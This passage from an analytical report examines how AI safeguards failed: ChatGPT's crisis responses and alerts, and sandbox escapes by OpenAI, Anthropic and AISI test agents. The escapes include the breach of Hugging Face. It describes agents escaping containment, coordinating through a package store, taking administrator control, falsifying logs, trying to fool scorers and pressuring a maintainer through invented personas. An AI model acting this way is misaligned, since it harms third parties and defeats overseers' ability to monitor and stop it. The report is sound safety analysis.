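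Compliance also means only that a response matched OpenAI's guidelines. It doesn't measure whether the user called a hotline or told a friend. Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even an expert's verdict on a single response is uncertain. On suicide and self-harm, they still found 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, which lends the automated scores some independent support.

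The 2026 update is harder to interpret because OpenAI reports how much safe responses improved but not the rates before or after. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training and a new feature, short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. When the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others.

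The missing rates matter because the 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In October 2025 OpenAI reported more than 95 percent reliability in long, difficult conversations about self-harm. A model that already gives safe responses 95 percent of the time can't give 50 percent more of them. The company must have used a harder test in 2026, started from a weaker model or calculated the improvement differently, so readers can't treat the two results as a trend. OpenAI also reports average scores for the summaries of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but these don't measure what happened to the people described.

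A service record would include the number of crisis conversations detected each month, the share of responses that a random audit found inadequate, and the results of a similar audit of conversations the detector did not flag. OpenAI evidently has some of these numbers, because estimating a 65 percent fall requires a rate before and after.

### Alerts to the police and to parents

When the chatbot's own response isn't enough, a safeguard can bring in a person. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others. The team can ban accounts and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. If the same policy applied earlier that year, Raine's account could have received 377 flags without anyone having to consider a referral. The table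 above codes this layer as "absent" rather than "failed" because OpenAI chose not to have it.

The risk of false alerts is a good reason for caution about referrals. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 1.35 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal intent, and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everybody else. It would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million wrongly, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be false. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but ten million cases a week would overwhelm a small team.

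A false alarm can also do harm. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI system at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. They note that there was no human confirmation step before the armed response. A record of referrals should therefore count people wrongly reported as well as threats missed.

Lawsuits over violence show how hard it is for outsiders to classify a missed threat. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, and the widow of one of them is suing OpenAI over the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports her allegation that the chatbot either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. On the case form, the first would be coded "failed" and the second "absent". These are allegations,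 and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on the mental health suits against it, saying that initial filings often leave out important facts.

A monitor may also flag an account that reviewers then decide not to report to the police. In that case, the form needs separate lines for the monitor, the review, any ban and the referral. If the reviewers correctly judged a threat to be serious but not imminent, a later attack would be evidence against the threshold for referral more than against the reviewers.

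Parents may be easier to alert than the police. OpenAI can now notify a parent when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, may test this safeguard. He died by suicide on 22 April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced the parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that ChatGPT was aware of his age, that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died.

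The right code for the parental alert depends on whether his account was linked to a parent's, a detail missing from the report. The alert failed if the accounts were linked. Otherwise, no alert was available, and the weakness is that the safeguard protects only families who set it up in advance. The parents' lawyers announced this suit and two others on 16 October 2026, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), so the court has yet to test these claims.

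Adults had no comparable safeguard until OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets a user over 18 choose someone to receive an alert. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal, died in July 2025, before the feature was introduced. Her mother alleges that she expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service, according to International Business Times UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The alert to a contact is therefore classed as "absent" in her case.

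Evaluating either kind of alert requires knowing the share of people at risk who have set it up and how often it works when they have. If one teenage account in ten were linked to a parent's, even a perfect alert would miss 90 percent of teenagers in crisis. In February 2026 OpenAI described families' engagement with parental controls as encouraging, but gave neither rate.

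## How limits on AI agents have performed

An AI agent can delete files or break into a server without writing anything harmful, so filters on its answers are not enough. Developers also confine agents to sandboxes, restrict their network access and permissions, monitor their actions and keep a way to shut them down. Most of the detailed cases in which these limits failed come from developers' own training and testing, where they often remove safeguards that they leave on for customers. Whoever keeps the record should therefore separate failures in training and testing from failures in customer use.

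### Agents in customers' hands

In the best-known failure in ordinary use, a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. As far as is known, the freeze was only an instruction that the agent could ignore, since nobody had to approve its commands. The case form lists the instruction as failed and the approval step as absent.

Few other customer cases have this much detail, and most of the sources behind the Agent Incident Registry leave out what the safeguards did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear sign that agents outside testing behave like the ones that attacked strangers during its own tests. This finding is weak reassurance because developers can search their own test runs for incidents but can't search customer sessions they have agreed not to store.

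### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent worked in a sealed container without direct internet access, but it could fetch software from an internal package store that had a connection to the outside. OpenAI intended these controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic, keep agents away from prohibited destinations and show which model had done what on the network.

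OpenAI had removed other safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. It disabled the filters that block dangerous hacking work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic action reviewer that OpenAI provides in Codex.

The remaining limits had been failing since May. On 8 May an agent in training got a task that required files from the internet. It tried and failed to get online through the package store. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents began to leave notes too. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access.

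On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a run of the hacking test ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is the clearest of the missed warnings that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes, because the tool had detected the activity and responders had identified its cause.

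The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known flaw and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Three attempts to get out failed that day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same store. The repair had lasted about 47 hours, with testing under way for less than a day of that time.

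### The breach by layer

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the following days from transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board in the package store, and that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

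Early on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face. About eleven and a half hours later, they ran their own commands on its production servers. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. On either account, the AI system's own actions started the incident, and no human attacker was involved.

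| Layer at OpenAI | What it did | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on hacking work | OpenAI had disabled them for the test | Switched off |
| Standing instructions and action reviewer from Codex | Not part of the test setup | Absent |
| The models' own training | Over 90 percent of the agents already active on the board joined the attack | Failed |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents found one another | Failed |
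| Sandbox | Two agents took control of the virtual machine around their container on 9 July | Failed |
| Block on direct internet access | Refused an agent's attempt on 9 July | Held |
| Package store as the controlled way out | Let agents reach the internet | Failed |
| Security monitoring | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none is known from the days of the attack | Partly worked |
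| Human review | Let the run continue on 27 June, acted on the later alerts | Partly worked |
| Shutdown | Stopped the test after the 19 July alert, about a week too late for Hugging Face | Partly worked |

The code for the models' training depends on which agents are counted. Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 (58 percent) attacked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, so the attackers were at most about 3.5 percent of all agents. The 58 percent figure is a better measure of the models' restraint, because agents that never found the board had no invitation to refuse. Many of the attackers recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

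These codes rest almost entirely on OpenAI's account. METR and OpenAI had agreed that the investigation would not cover how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Wijk and colleagues give the agreed start as 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore provides little independent evidence about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

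The two accounts conflict on whether agents corrupted the logs that people use to code incidents. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified part of the record of what they ran or what came back. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small trials that required visible preparation, so a thorough reader could still find them, but the researchers couldn't rule out more elaborate ones. A compiler should code the integrity of these logs as "unknown" until somebody explains the difference.

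### Who noticed the breach

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which a language model that sorts the company's security signals helped to flag, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off the agents on 13 July and told the public three days later, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe.

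OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, after an alert that agents were attacking its own research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had used them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face.

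The time to attribution depends on where one starts the clock:

| Starting point | Date | Days until attribution on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents | 12 May | 69 |
| First internet access through the store | 26 May | 55 |
| Alert that staff traced to the hacking test | 27 June | 23 |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 1 |

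The one-day figure shows that OpenAI investigated quickly once it began. The nine-day figure is the fairest measure of how long it took to recognise the harm to Hugging Face. Recognition could have taken longer, since the alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI itself.

Other companies' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The investigators first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. A filter's record should include false alarms like these, although a search for harm caused by AI systems would miss them.

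The agents did limited damage compared with the access they had. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and misused an account and a rented server belonging to other people. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public.

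### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues the safeguards around its products would have prevented or caught most of this. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software that surround its models in Codex cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. When OpenAI ran the action reviewer on transcripts from the breach, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also says its new monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

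These are replays, so they belong with test results. They make it plausible that a customer's agent would have behaved better, but they don't show that the outcome would have changed. The security team received an alert on 27 June, found the cause and let the run continue. An earlier alert in July would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and these agents shared what they discovered.

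Anthropic likewise argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own breaches, but it gives no test result to support this.

### Other breaches in brief

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began to search its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude reached the internet from test environments supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company, and broke into three organisations. The table lists these cases with three others.

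| Case | First layer to fail | Who noticed | Delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four test runs | Network barrier (absent) | Anthropic, from old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of Anthropic's cases | Credentials taken, and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5, one test run | Network barrier (absent) | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Date of the run unknown | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and a security company lost credentials |
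| Unreleased Claude model, one test run | Network barrier (absent) | Anthropic, from old transcripts | Date of the run unknown | One company's web application compromised |
| Google's Gemini, outside laboratory's test | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months until Google told the public | Three companies hacked |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | OpenAI | 54 days to notice, 30 more to tell the government | Unauthorised access to a statistics portal |
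| Replit agent, customer's project | Instruction to freeze changes (failed) | Apparently the user | Unknown, probably short | Live database deleted |

The term "first layer" can be misleading in the Anthropic cases. The missing network barrier came first, but the next layer, the models' own training, performed differently in each case. Opus 4.7 identified the system it had reached as real in all four runs, and continued. Mythos 5 concluded that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided that it was in a simulation. The unreleased model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. A coder would record the training as "failed" for the two released models and "partly worked" for the unreleased one. Anthropic sees signs of improvement in the newest model, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

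An outside safeguard did better than Anthropic's in the Mythos 5 case. The public software registry where Claude had uploaded the malicious package removed it automatically after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, so this is another case rated "partly worked".

Anthropic's search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Breaches were therefore rare across Anthropic's testing as a whole, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude broke in when the network was open. The 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access in some way, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had an open connection. If only 60 did, to use an invented number, one in ten of those ended in a break-in.

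### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in its July 2026 tests, so the tests measure something different from these breaches, though they are sometimes grouped together. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured the project's maintainer through several people it had invented.

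The runs divide by model as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to about 8% |

The intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs, but one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, too few to establish that any of them is safer.

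The 10 runs show how often these models went out of bounds when almost nothing prevented it, so none of these percentages is the failure rate of a safeguard. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters, had not limited which websites the agents could visit, and had not told them to leave real people alone. It also had no monitor designed to follow the test as it ran. In a service record, the runs would help to estimate how often demands on a safeguard arise. If a developer restored a filter that missed one in ten such runs, about 0.8 percent of all runs would get through, but the AISI tests can't be used to estimate that miss rate because the filters were off.

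Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox. But AISI says that no agent tried to, so the sandbox was not tested. Anyone compiling a record should not count this as 122 successes or use it to calculate a success rate.

A few safeguards were put to the test. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring therefore partly worked, and the shutdown worked. Independently of AISI's technical safeguards, the project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human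 vigilance.

### What the cases have in common

Faulty test tasks gave agents more reason to go out of bounds in several cases. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude went looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its assigned target. AISI found that some of its instructions wrongly led agents to believe that there was no permitted solution. Faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation, since some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

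A severity field for agents should record whether the task was solvable. An agent that works for days on an impossible task may try every route out of the sandbox, and so test it far more than an agent that finds the answer in ten minutes.

How the incidents were detected varies more. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic found its three incidents itself, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. At OpenAI and AISI, the decisive alerts came from general security tools. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI cases, no monitor designed to watch the agents raised the alarm that ended the incident.

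The most important pattern is that one fault often disabled several layers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It took a different form in each organisation:

- At OpenAI, agents shared one package store. Through it they reached the internet, left one another messages and exchanged stolen credentials, and they could do much of this before they had gained control of it. The network limit and the separation between agents failed together.
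- At Anthropic, the belief that the tests had no internet access was false. It left the network open, and it also weakened the model's restraint, because the instructions told Claude that everything it met was simulated. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran.
- At AISI, the decision to measure the models' maximum ability removed the filters and the network limit at once.

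In OpenAI's case, weak containment during training may also have gradually weakened the model's own restraint, the next layer in the July test. Some agents received a reward in training after finding an unintended way around an obstacle, which taught the model to look for more. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. That model had also trained while the message board and the hidden route to the internet were available.

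An invented example shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose that three layers each miss one escape attempt in ten, for unrelated reasons. Together they miss one in 1,000. Now add a shared fault that disables all three in one attempt out of 50. The total miss rate becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about one in 48. A fourth layer of the same quality would hardly help if the shared fault disabled it as well, since the rate would still be about one in 50. Making the shared fault half as common would nearly halve the misses, to about one in 91. The case form should therefore have a field for dependencies, in which the coder names any service, credential or assumption on which several layers relied.

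### What changed afterwards

OpenAI removed the package store from the environment where the agents had worked. It now requires risky code to run in a stronger sandbox, behind two separate layers of network isolation. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding work, now also covers the training and testing of its leading models. When it published its technical report in August, it was still developing a tool to halt every run of a given type at once.

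A later case tested some of these repairs. On 20 September 2026, a model in training got past a network limit, and the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led to a response had come 11 days after internet access resumed. Detection was much faster in this case, but the network limit had failed again, and the automatic shutdown also failed. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered in August, does not test the repairs because it happened in June, before OpenAI made them.

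Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists conditions for the restart, including changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers and the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work. Safeguards are not called on during a pause, so anyone compiling the record should leave those weeks out of any count of time without an incident.

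Anthropic has also changed how it audits models before release, because its earlier audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The new tests include a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution. The challenge closely reproduces the conditions of the breaches, so it is a good check on whether the same failure would recur, but a model that passes might still behave badly in a situation Anthropic has not anticipated.

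AISI announced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It is also searching its past tests for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. The search may find older cases, and whoever keeps the record should date them by when the agent acted, so that they don't look like failures of the new controls.

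## Whether failures concentrate where the hazard exceeds the design

If safeguards fail mainly when a hazard is worse than their builders planned for, developers should build stronger ones. If they fail mainly under conditions they should have withstood, developers would gain more from looking for mistakes in design, settings and upkeep. Flood engineers faced the same question after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005. They had the advantage of being able to estimate how high the water stood both at walls that failed and at walls that held.

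### The New Orleans levees

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the flood defences, set up a task force of about 150 engineers and scientists to investigate how the defences had performed, and outside panels reviewed the work. *Overview of New Orleans Levee Failures* (Sills, Vroman and colleagues, 2008) summarises the results. In all but four of about 50 major breaches, water ran over the top and washed away the soil that made up the levee or supported the wall. The other four were floodwalls that gave way while the water was still well below their tops.

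| Floodwall | Water level at failure | Top of the wall | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th Street Canal | 2.2 m | 3.8 m | Weak clay under the levee slid |
| London Avenue Canal, north | 2.7 m | 3.9 m | Water pressure in the sand below let the levee slide |
| London Avenue Canal, south | 2.9 m | 3.9 m | Seeping water washed out the sand below |
| Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, east side | 3.1 m | Unknown, but water topped the rest of the wall more than two hours later | The foundation gave way |

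The water levels are estimates. The task force used eyewitness accounts, dated photographs and stopped clocks in flooded houses to work out when each wall broke, then looked up how high the water stood at that time.

Probably close to 46 of the 50 breaches, or 92 percent, happened beyond the design, since Sills and colleagues say that the surge and waves greatly exceeded the design criteria in most places. The exact number is uncertain because some levees had sunk below their intended height and others were unfinished, so water could run over them without exceeding the level they were supposed to hold back. A committee of the National Academies that reviewed the task force's work asked for clearer statements about which breaches occurred where the water had exceeded the authorised level of protection.

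The four early failures caused a disproportionately large share of the damage. *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, a chapter of a US Senate inquiry's report, attributes the flooding of the heart of the city to the breaches on the 17th Street and London Avenue canals. About 130 million cubic metres of water collected in that part of New Orleans. Two-thirds of it came through breaches, although some of those were in walls further east that the water had overtopped. Near the fourth early failure, one resident saw water enter his home shortly after 4:30 a.m., and it had reached the ceiling by 5:00.

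The investigators also looked at sections that had held, because a list of failed sections alone would suggest that levees collapse when water runs over them. Levees of compacted clay mostly survived overtopping with little erosion, and T-walls (floodwalls with a wide concrete base on deep piles) also did well. Levees of sandy, silty material that builders had pumped into place suffered severe damage, and I-walls (thin walls on steel sheets driven into a levee) did badly. Water ran over both groups, so the height of the water cannot be the whole explanation.

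The comparison also mattered for repairs, as the engineering magazine ENR pointed out. The Corps no longer trusted the many miles of I-wall still standing along the canals, but it couldn't replace them all before the next hurricane. It decided to reduce the load on them by building gates at the canal mouths and keeping the water inside at a safe level.

All four early failures were in I-walls, and the designers had overlooked the same mechanism in each. As the canal rose, a gap opened between the wall and the soil on the water side. Water filled the gap and pressed on the wall's full depth. A structure's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, and the structure should fail when the factor drops below 1. The 17th Street wall had a factor of 1.30, the minimum allowed. The gap reduced it by about a quarter, to roughly 0.98. The designers had also overestimated the strength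 of the soil, and the two errors together caused the wall to fail before the water reached the design level.

The Corps had tested a similar wall at full size in 1985. The wall did not move as engineers had predicted, but nobody reported a gap, and a plastic sheet over the wall would have hidden any gap that formed. Sills and colleagues say the test created a false sense of security. AI developers run the same risk when they test a safeguard only for the failures they expect.

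### Failure rate and share of failures

Engineers use a fragility curve to show how likely a structure is to fail at each level of a hazard. A common form is:

P(h) = Φ(ln(h/θ)/β)

- P(h) is the probability of failure at hazard level h.
- h is the level of the hazard, here as a multiple of the design level. At h = 2, the hazard is twice what the designers planned for.
- θ (theta) is the level at which half of such structures fail.
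- β (beta) describes how widely their strength varies. If β is small, nearly all of them fail close to θ.
- ln is the natural logarithm. It makes a hazard of half θ as far below the midpoint as a hazard of twice θ is above it.
- Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability. It is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, so Φ(0) is 50 percent.

Suppose that θ is 1.5 times the design level and β is 0.4. At the design level, ln(1/1.5) is −0.405. Dividing by 0.4 gives −1.01, and Φ(−1.01) is about 16 percent. At twice the design level, ln(2/1.5) is 0.288, which gives 0.72 and a failure probability of about 76 percent. If the safeguard faces 95 demands at the design level and five at twice that level, the expected results are:

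| Hazard | Demands | Chance of failure | Expected failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the design level | 95 | 16% | 15 | 79% |
| Twice the design level | 5 | 76% | 4 | 21% |

The safeguard is almost five times as likely to fail on a severe demand, but about four in five of its failures happen on demands it should have handled. In this example, "failures concentrate beyond the design" is true if it means that the failure rate is higher there, but false if it means that most failures happen there. A developer needs the rate to judge whether a stronger attacker is more likely to get through, and the share of failures to judge which repairs would prevent the most failures.

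The share of failures beyond the design depends heavily on the mix of demands. With this curve, most failures would lie beyond the design only if more than about one demand in six were at twice the design level. The share also depends on the safeguard's quality, and a high share can be a sign of a good safeguard. If θ were 2.5, the same 100 demands would produce about one failure at the design level and 1.4 at twice that level, so there would be few failures and most would lie beyond the design.

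A fragility curve also misleads if it leaves out a fault. The New Orleans designers would have put θ well above the design level for the 17th Street wall, because they didn't know about the gap. For AI, h also has no agreed unit. Expert hours, number of attempts and an attacker's skill are candidates, but nobody has established how to combine them.

### Sorting the AI cases

Even without a number for severity, someone compiling the record can sort failures by whether the hazard exceeded what the safeguard was designed to handle. Safeguards that were switched off and safeguards that never existed need their own groups, because neither kind would stop even an amateur. The table sorts individual safeguards, not whole incidents.

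| Group | Safeguard and case | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond design | Anthropic's weapons filter, venom and toxin projects | The filter targets novices and known weapons; these were experts working on new compounds | No |
| Beyond design | OpenAI's package store as the controlled way out, July 2026 | Agents exploited an unknown flaw and shared what they learned | Yes: agents had already got out through the store in May |
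| Within design | OpenAI's human review, 27 June | Staff knew the cause and could have stopped the run | Little |
| Within design | OpenAI's manual shutdown, 20 September | Staff took about 150 minutes; OpenAI's own limit was 30 | Little |
| Within design | OpenAI's automatic shutdown, 20 September | OpenAI expected it to stop the run | Partly: the cause is unknown |
| Within design | ChatGPT's crisis responses, Adam Raine | A long conversation with a distressed teenager is ordinary use | Yes: OpenAI says he disguised his intentions |
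| Within design | Claude's refusals, GTG-1002 espionage | Lying about the purpose and splitting up the job are familiar tricks | Yes: Anthropic believes a state sponsored the group |
| Within design | Instruction to freeze changes, Replit | An ordinary coding job with no attacker | Yes: a mere instruction may not count as a safeguard |
| Switched off or misconfigured | Hacking filters in OpenAI's and AISI's July tests | Testers disabled them to measure full ability | No |
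| Switched off or misconfigured | Network barrier in Anthropic's hacking tests | A miscommunication left the internet open | Partly: no barrier was there, so it could go in the last group |
| Switched off or misconfigured | OpenAI's network filter, 20 September | The model used a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system | Partly: it found the fault only by probing |
| Not present | Approval of the Replit agent's commands | Nobody had to approve them | No |
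| Not present | Parental controls and police referral, Adam Raine | OpenAI introduced the first after his death and excluded self-harm from the second | No |
| Not present | Image filter, Almendralejo | The app did not restrict images of identifiable minors | No |
| Not present | Monitoring of agents' reasoning, OpenAI's July test | OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work | Little |

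Some of these placements rest on new details. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* identifies the DNS setting as the weakness in September. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi quotes a journalist's report that OpenAI runs models under evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default. This fits the last row, although general security tools did cover that environment.

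Anthropic's network barrier has the outcome code "absent" because it was not in place on the day, but the grouping depends on why it was missing. Anthropic intended to have a barrier, so checking the settings would probably have revealed the mistake. The image app's makers would first have had to decide to build a filter.

The hazard exceeded the design in only two of the 15 rows, and one of those is disputed. This count is weak evidence against the claim, because the cases are those with the most detailed public accounts, not a random sample, and several rows come from the same few incidents. Other cases, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, can't be classified because too little is known about the safeguards.

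The seven rows in the last two groups still affect the failure rate. If a safeguard is off, misconfigured or missing in a share m of demands, whatever their severity, the overall chance of failure is m + (1 − m) × P(h). If m is 30 percent, the failure rate in the earlier example rises from 16 to 41 percent at the design level and from 76 to 83 percent at twice that level. Severe demands are then about twice as likely to succeed as ordinary ones, instead of five times as likely. About 90 percent of failures would occur at the design level, and making the safeguard stronger would not prevent most of them.

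### Why OpenAI's limits failed

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its incidents to a lack of sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour and to its models advancing faster than it could have predicted. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, described the cause as "a combination" of the two.

These reasons would place a failure in different groups. Unexpectedly capable models suggest that the hazard exceeded the design, while insufficient controls suggest that OpenAI should have been able to contain it. A combination of these reasons may well describe the six incidents as a group, but it doesn't help someone compiling the record classify any one of them.

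Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the controls. The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, she wrote that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing, as Common Dreams reported. She also objected to calling the models "rogue" because, in her view, they had a faulty reward and were doing a task that OpenAI had assigned them and given them the access to do. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented the breach entirely, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

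Much of the evidence supports her on the controls. OpenAI's technical report says that agents built their first message board with a shared login the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Separate logins for each run are an ordinary precaution. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew, for *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, that such a test should run in an environment with no internet connection. That would have closed the route to Hugging Face. The agents needed software packages, but OpenAI could perhaps have supplied a fixed offline copy. Disconnecting the test would not by itself have protected OpenAI's internal systems, which the agents also attacked, so "entirely" may be too strong.

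Her claim about the task is harder to accept. OpenAI did tell the models to hack, but the test was supposed to measure whether they could find and exploit flaws in the assigned software on their own. Breaking into another company to get an advantage was out of scope, and many of the agents recognised this in their reasoning. We can judge the sandbox without resolving this disagreement, because it had to contain whatever the agents tried, whether they were following a faulty reward or pursuing something more like a goal.

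In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi blames both the controls and the models. He calls the breaches failures of infrastructure and monitoring, but considers the models' willingness to attack real targets the more important failure. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. On the example curve, if the hazard rose from the design level to 1.5 times that level, an unchanged safeguard's chance of failure would increase from 16 to 50 percent.

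The strongest argument that the July breach exceeded the design is that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws and cooperated in ways OpenAI had not expected. This argument was weaker in July than in May because, although the flaw that agents used on 8 July was new, the warnings of May and June had made the route familiar. OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. This failure to pass on information explains why they underestimated the hazard, but it doesn't show that the hazard was unforeseeable.

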